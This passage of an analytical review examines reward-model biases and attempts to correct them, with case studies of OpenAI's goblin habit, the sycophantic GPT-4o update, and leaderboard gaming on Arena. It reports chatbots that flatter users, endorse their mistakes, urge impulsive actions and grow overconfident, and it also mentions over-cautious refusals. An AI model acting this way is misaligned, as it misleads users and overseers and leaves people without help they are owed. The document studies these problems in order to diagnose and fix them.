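On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by nearly seven points and hardly reduced the correlation. Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, later balanced WebGPT again, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. But the policy they trained lost to the ordinary one 45% of the time and won 25%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, which suggests that balancing had overcorrected.

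Reweighting comparisons instead of discarding them can have side effects that don't show up in an average. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the Skywork data to reduce dependence on style, overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed. But on one set of harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy in the easy comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight made the reward model less dependent on length, but also weakened the evidence that harmless requests should be answered.

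Adding counterfactual pairs is a more targeted approach. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled as the worse one. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. People had chosen it 33.7% of the time, so the gap shrank from 26.4 points to 11.5. The test had fewer than 100 pairs for length, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

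Flaws in the pairs carry over into the correction. If the lengthened answers also contain more jargon, fine-tuning will teach the model to mark down jargon too.

### Editing the reward model

Fein and colleagues leave the comparisons alone and change what the reward model does with an answer. Before it produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, here written as a vector h. To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged h over padded correct solutions to maths problems, averaged it again over concise correct solutions, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is the direction p. They then removed some or all of h's component along p:

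$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

At α = 1 nothing is left in that direction. If the model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum w⊤h, as is usual, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$$

For example, let w⊤p be 0.5, and let p⊤h be 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction adds 2 points to the padded answer's score and 0.5 to the concise one's, giving the padded answer a 1.5-point advantage. Setting α to 1 removes this advantage, along with the effect of anything else the direction represents.

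Leaving h alone and replacing the weights w with w − α(w⊤p)p would give the same result. Changing the activations at this point is therefore equivalent to changing the *reward head*, the layer that turns activations into a score. BiasReducer, a method published in September 2026, edits the reward head itself. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains two heads, one for length and one for quality, and discards the length head before training the policy.

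Removing a direction worked well for length. In DeBERTa, the older reward model with a strong preference for long answers, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Skywork-Llama-8B had penalised padded solutions because its developers had overcorrected, so the slight rise in its correlation, from 0.27 to 0.31, was also an improvement.

A similar edit for hedging reduced the reward models' penalty on hedged answers. The models still scored the direct answer higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and scored the hedged answer higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The edit for answer order significantly reduced that bias in three of the five models.

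The right edit strength, α, varies between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, recorded which label the reward model scored highest, and correlated that choice with whether the model had ranked the answer correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation was 0.18 before the edit, 0.39 at α = 1 and almost zero at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 before the edit to 0.13 at α = 1, so the full edit removed much of the useful information in that model's label choices.

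The method needs little data and no retraining of the reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, position or combined edits, and did not change with the hedging edit. The researchers call this "non-inferior", but they allowed a drop of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. A developer choosing among those five would want a stricter test.

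Lamparth and colleagues also used the edited models to choose among 64 answers. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. For a modern reward model, the edit appears to remove a bias while leaving its ability to pick correct solutions almost unchanged.

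This treatment did not correct sycophancy. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right, and the better ones do. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured agreement with a correct suggestion 96% of the time and with a wrong one 24% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce the second figure without reducing the first or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues also class the models' preference for particular writing styles as resistant, because it is entangled with content and may have several sources that vary with the prompt.

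### Penalising the feature in the reward

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract points for the feature during training. Penalizing length takes one line of code, but it is hard to know how much to subtract for agreeing with a user's mistake. If the penalty is too small, the habit grows, and if it is too large, the policy may contradict users needlessly.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and replace the reward r with r − λA. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers from the starting policy. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by exp(−λ/β). The two effects cancel when

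$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

This penalty produces the policy closest to the uncorrected one, as measured by KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The relative probabilities of the agreeing answers stay exactly as training without the penalty would have left them, as do those of the correcting answers.

In the example where raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.405 more than every correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then exp(0.405/β), so λ* is 0.405 for any β. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers agreement from 96% to its starting rate of 30%. The penalty is meant only to prevent an increase, so a policy that was sycophantic before preference training will still be sycophantic afterwards.

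When scores vary within each group, the penalty needed depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example, every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are persuasive enough to score 3. The smallest penalty needed is 0 at β = 1, 0.525 at β = 0.5 and 1.70 at β = 0.1, where a lower β means stronger optimisation. A developer who set the penalty at 0.525 and later trained at β = 0.1 would get a policy that agreed almost every time.

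Even the correct penalty controls only how often the policy agrees with users' mistakes. At β = 0.5 that rate would stay at 30%, but the persuasive answers would make up more than 95% of the agreeing answers instead of 5%.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It holds agreement steady only on average. Suppose the gap is 0.405 on half of these prompts and zero on the rest, with agreement starting at 30% on both. At β = 0.2, a shared penalty of about 0.245 keeps the average at 30%, but the policy then agrees 49% of the time on the first half and 11% on the second.

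All of this is theory, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Detecting agreement is hard because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through emphasis alone. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

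Some practical evidence supports the general approach. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a reward model's activations to estimate how sycophantic a response was, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the response's score. They had the reward model choose among up to 32 pieces of feedback on poems. With one reward model, sycophancy rose as the number of candidates grew, but fell when the penalty was applied. With another, it was already falling, and the penalty made it fall further. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the paper did not report whether the chosen feedback was good.

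### Optimising less

The remaining option is to train less, by raising β, stopping earlier or choosing among fewer answers. This needs no detector and works on biases nobody has identified, but it also weakens the useful effects of the score. In the earlier example with misleading answers, raising β from 0.5 to 1 removes most of them, but also some of the good answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors aren't rare enough.

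Developers can also reduce optimisation by accident. If a correction halves the spread of a reward model's scores, the policy behaves as though β had doubled. All its learned behaviours weaken, including the one the developer was trying to remove, so the correction may appear to have worked. Ranking accuracy can't reveal this, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

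### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Unwanted features tend to occur together. Expressing doubt takes extra words, for instance, so a penalty on length also discourages doubt, which many reward models already score lower. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, where suppressing one bias moves the optimisation pressure to another.

To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was

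$$r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer that was 50 tokens longer had to earn four more points from the reward model to break even. They trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. For TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

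| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Changed a correct answer when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called it a success. But on TriviaQA, the policies trained at λ = 8 were wrong more often and stated higher confidence. That confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so preference training alone doesn't explain them.

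The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence about what training optimized instead. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the other four. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence among the policy's own answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. Either measurement would help explain the fall in accuracy.

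The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A single AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the TriviaQA answers.

In other systems, a penalty may push the policy towards a different fault. Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty on three other language models and found that the policies still got worse late in training, apparently through over-cautious refusals. A penalty could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A length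 penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although in their training experiment the tendency to give in to objections did not change significantly.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell success from failure

A reward model benchmark uses answers collected in advance. But the effect of a correction depends on the answers the policy produces, which the correction changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

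The proof uses one reward model and four starting policies. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, and the reward is the sum of the three. The correction removes length from the reward, which leaves confidence plus quality. The three features are unrelated in the test set, so the correction appears to remove length and affect nothing else.

Among a starting policy's own answers, they may be related. Before the correction, rewarding length also rewarded whatever tended to accompany it. If longer answers from that policy were less confident, the reward for length was holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. In the proof's setting, where the features follow a normal distribution with variance one, the changes are

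$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{lc}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{lq}}{\beta}$$

where ρ is the correlation of length with confidence or with quality among the starting policy's answers. The table shows four cases at β = 1. The signs in the confidence column are the reverse of those in the proof, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
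|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a second bias has grown |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too. Adding questions about confidence would not help, because they would not measure how the starting policy's features are related.

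The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also requires the test answers to differ from the starting policy's answers. If the testers sample answers from the starting policy and know β, they can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/β). This estimate fails under strong optimisation, when the trained policy mostly produces answers that were too rare under the starting policy to appear in the sample.

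A published correction shows a similar problem in practice. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to the relationship between length and score and subtract it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to the five reward models that Fein's team had tested. Over all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average correlation between length and score, ignoring sign, fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so by this measure the correction nearly removed the bias.

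But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose questions that call for long answers also get higher scores, while length makes no difference among the answers to any one question. The fitted curve will still lower the scores of longer answers, so the shorter answer to each question will now win. Something like this seems to have happened on AlpacaEval, where Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's within-prompt correlation between length and score went from +0.09 to −0.23. On maths problems the correlations moved the other way, and all four newer models became more dependent on length.

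The correction had mixed effects on the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, two models chose worse answers and two chose better ones. Length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected versions ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. On maths problems, AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9% accuracy, while the others changed little. The direction-removal method did better on four of the five models but worse on AllenAI's, whose win rate was 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein developed that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

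### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked. In five, including the direction-removal method, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that the policy improved by some measure but did not track the other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's outputs. None of the 30 measured confidence in those outputs, although a length penalty is quite likely to affect it.

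The corrections may still have worked, and some of the twelve improvements are large. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data. The length-controlled win rate of the resulting policy rose from 19% to 37%, while its answers got shorter. A hidden side effect probably didn't outweigh that gain, but the published figures can't rule out a smaller one.

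Independent tests don't always reproduce such gains. ODIN reported better policies at the same answer length, but when Bu and colleagues tried its method on other data, the resulting policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 31%. Their own version, which keeps some reward for length on prompts that call for a long answer, won 37% and lost 28%, with shorter answers on average. Removing length from the reward on every prompt can reduce quality, perhaps because length is useful information on some of them.

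### Measuring the trained policy's own outputs

Lamparth and colleagues prescribe that the developer optimise the same starting policy twice, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. A short run of reinforcement learning is enough, or best-of-N if training is too expensive. The developer then measures both sets of outputs for correctness and for several features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, unless one of these was the target.

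| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rose | Success | Improvement, with side effects |
| Quality unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The developer should measure correctness with a method that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, because otherwise the score may rise along with the bias. The developer should also test more than one kind of task, since MMLU alone would have missed the damage that showed up on TriviaQA. The outcome can depend on the starting policy, so the developer should repeat the comparison with a second policy from a different model family.

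If quality falls, the developer should try the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves on the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed information the reward model needed, and adjusting its strength won't help. A good result applies only to the features the developer measured, so a policy that passes on length, confidence and sycophancy could still have started refusing too many requests.

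## Released chatbots: habits traced to rewards, ratings and public votes

Some habits get past every check and remain in the released chatbot. A developer could test whether an evaluator caused such a habit by training the same model twice, with and without the suspected reward, and comparing the results. That is expensive for a large commercial model, and outsiders can't do it. Most explanations of these habits therefore rely on less direct evidence, such as a comparison between two versions or a reward signal found to favour the habit.

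### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched that November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after such an increase, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

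Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This setting gave the model a hidden instruction to be playful, enthusiastic about knowledge and never too serious. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

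That alone doesn't show that training was responsible, since an instruction to be playful will produce some mentions of goblins by itself. OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

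Because the outputs answered the same task, the result can't come from tasks that both invite goblins and earn high scores. But the outputs were not matched to differ only in the goblins. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and a reward for playfulness should score it higher. Training would spread the goblins whether the reward favored the goblins themselves or the playfulness, since it amplifies whatever tends to accompany a high score. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the score difference or the number of datasets (16 out of 21 would be 76.2%, but larger numbers could give the same percentage), so outsiders can't work out how fast the habit should have grown.

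### How the habit outlasted the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instruction. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction as in samples with it. Such spread is possible because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

The same proportional increase can still leave very different rates. OpenAI published no rates, so the ones here are invented. If training raised the rate with Nerdy from one in 100 answers to one in 20, the same fivefold increase might raise the rate in other answers from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Few users would notice the second increase at first.

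The habit could then grow through reused training data. Developers often use a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made mentions of goblins more common, some of those examples will contain them. A model that imitates these examples will mention goblins more often in its own training runs, which may supply further examples. The habit can then persist without any reward that favours it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

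OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. For Codex, the company added an instruction that forbids talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

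OpenAI's explanation is plausible and unusually detailed for a commercial model, but nobody outside the company can inspect the rewards or the data. The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality is weak evidence about the reward, because the withdrawal also removed the instruction behind most of them. The habit survived in GPT-5.5 without the personality, but this doesn't show how much of it came from imitated examples and how much from the reward. Results from a model trained after the fixes would be a better test, but OpenAI reports none.

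### Thumbs-up feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

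OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

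A hypothetical example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer two points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the reward gap in favour of agreement is

$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

At w = 0.3 the gap is −0.1, and at w = 0.4 it is +0.2. If a policy agreed 30% of the time before training, training at β = 0.1 would lower that to 14% with the first weight and raise it to 76% with the second. Developers who adjust several signals at once could easily cross such a threshold without noticing.

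OpenAI hasn't shown that this is what happened. Restoring the old version confirmed that the update was responsible, but it undid all the changes at once. The company published no measurements of sycophancy and no results from a model trained without the thumbs signal, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The suspicion is reasonable, since people in experiments also rate affirming replies more highly.

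The two posts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. The first describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second describes an additional reward added in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood it to be the first use of such a reward and considered any training on thumbs-up data risky.

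### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the update. The update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

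OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the new reward had taught the model to win users' approval, a trial that measured approval was bound to look favourable, whatever the quality of the model's advice. A few experts were uneasy, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

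OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can block a launch based on human judgement alone, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in training. These changes might not have caught the goblin references, which became more frequent from one model to the next until employees and users noticed them.

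### Where "delve" might come from

Many readers associate words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" with chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models learn this vocabulary from preference training. They had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One had only been pretrained, and Meta had given the other, called Instruct, further training that included DPO.

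| | Uses per million words, pretrained version | Uses per million words, Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version, and used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. Of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of AI text, 28 were on the list. The largest percentage increases are unreliable because 0.6 uses per million means only one or two occurrences in the pretrained version's output. "Radar" is on the list because a few abstracts were about radar.

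The comparison shows that the vocabulary appears after pretraining. It can't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta also trained the Instruct version to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of particular words, and they ran an experiment with people to look for more direct evidence.

They had the Instruct model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then scored each version by how many suspect words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 187 participants, mainly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants picked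 the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time.

Even a preference that slight could matter, because it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, which at β = 0.1 would raise a policy's use of the wordier style from 50% to 72%. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the published tests suggest. The main test (p < 0.01) treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and puts the rate at 0.524, but the published test compares this with zero rather than with 0.5, the rate expected if there were no preference. By the paper's figures, 0.524 is about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

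"Nuanced" had the largest increase of all, but when the wordier version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out as typical of AI, though they hadn't planned this comparison. They had also removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words because of the public backlash against them, so the experiment did not directly test whether raters ever liked "delve".

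If raters do like such words, the reason is also unknown. Someone skimming an unfamiliar text might take scholarly words as a sign of quality. Young raters might favour words that were already coming into fashion, since nearly all of the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots existed. Some commentators suggest that the words are more common in the English of the countries where raters live, but Juzek and Ward report that follow-up research hasn't confirmed this.

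### A version of Llama 4 for the voters

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by public vote. Its rankings attract press coverage and influence which models companies promote, so developers have a strong incentive to train models to rank well. The votes can therefore affect how a model is trained even if no developer fits a reward model to them.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the clearest example. A version of its Maverick model took second place on LMArena, but testers found that the downloadable model performed quite differently, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version". LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the software developer and blogger Willison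 (2025) reproduced. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to an experimental version. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the version's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not explicitly say that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. It denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used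 different models for different benchmarks.

When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd. The difference in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the site have nearly the same score. The comparison is still the best evidence here that a developer changed a model's standing by optimising it for an evaluator, since the same kind of voters judged both versions and the site's operators confirmed the experimental one's purpose.

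What the voters liked is less clear. The experimental version fell only from second to fifth when the site statistically controlled for style. Voters may have liked something the control doesn't cover, such as its tone, or the control may have removed too little of the effect of length and formatting. Some of its answers may also have been better.

### Picking the winner from many private versions

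A developer can also exploit a public vote without training on it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested several unreleased versions under false names, then published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten versions and Meta tested 27, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images.

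This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, because luck helps to decide which one is highest. With 3,000 votes, mostly on close matches, a score has a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{400/\ln 10}{\sqrt{3000/4}}\approx 6.3\ \text{points}$$

The best of 50 equally good versions would then score about 14 points above their true level through luck alone. Arena's *Our response* gives a similar estimate of 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

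Singh and colleagues claim much larger gains, but these depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. As Arena objects, the researchers simulated scores with a spread they chose themselves. Their figures are also inconsistent, with one passage giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions and another about 50 points for 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

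They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a model received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. Arena correctly replies that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margin of error, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company allowed to publish whichever score is higher benefits from that error.

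Arena's reply is better for the long run, because it keeps collecting votes after a model's release and the part of the score that was due to luck disappears. Any lasting advantage must then come from a version that voters prefer, and Arena considers it good for companies to find that version early. This is right if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. If the goal is accuracy or sound advice, choosing the most popular of 27 versions favors the same tastes as training a reward model on the votes would. Willison also objects that the practice rewards companies for submitting many versions, while the public never learns how the other versions scored.

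### Who gets the votes and prompts

Companies whose models appear more often on the site also receive more of its users' prompts, which they can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 83 models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%.

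To see how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of Arena data and other examples. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of a Llama model of similar size.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
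| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the site. They may be right, but MMLU doesn't measure the quality of open-ended answers, so the gain could be partly real. Arena points out that no human voted in this experiment, and a GPT-4o judge may reward the style of Arena answers more than people would. Old prompts clearly do help to predict new ones, since in the data the researchers received from the site, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

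Retired models cause a different problem, because the ranking still uses their old results. If users' questions have since changed, those results compare models on tasks unlike the current ones. In a simulation with four models and a shifting mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. The study counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

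Both sides in this dispute have a stake in it. Most of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which submits its own models and felt that the site had shown them too rarely. Arena was defending its own leaderboard. It says a policy it published in March 2024 let every company test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

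Arena has since tightened some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must now confirm in writing that the version it tests is identical to the one it will release, and the site removes a model if the two differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a version of the policy from April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models. The site has published its ranking code and logged changes to its methods since July 2025. Some newer leaderboards for AI agents rely partly on measured results instead of votes. One counts how often an agent's commands fail, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

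These rules would keep Meta's experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta released that version. They still let a company test many versions and release the most popular one. In its response to the study, Arena promised to state that every company may do this. It also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.
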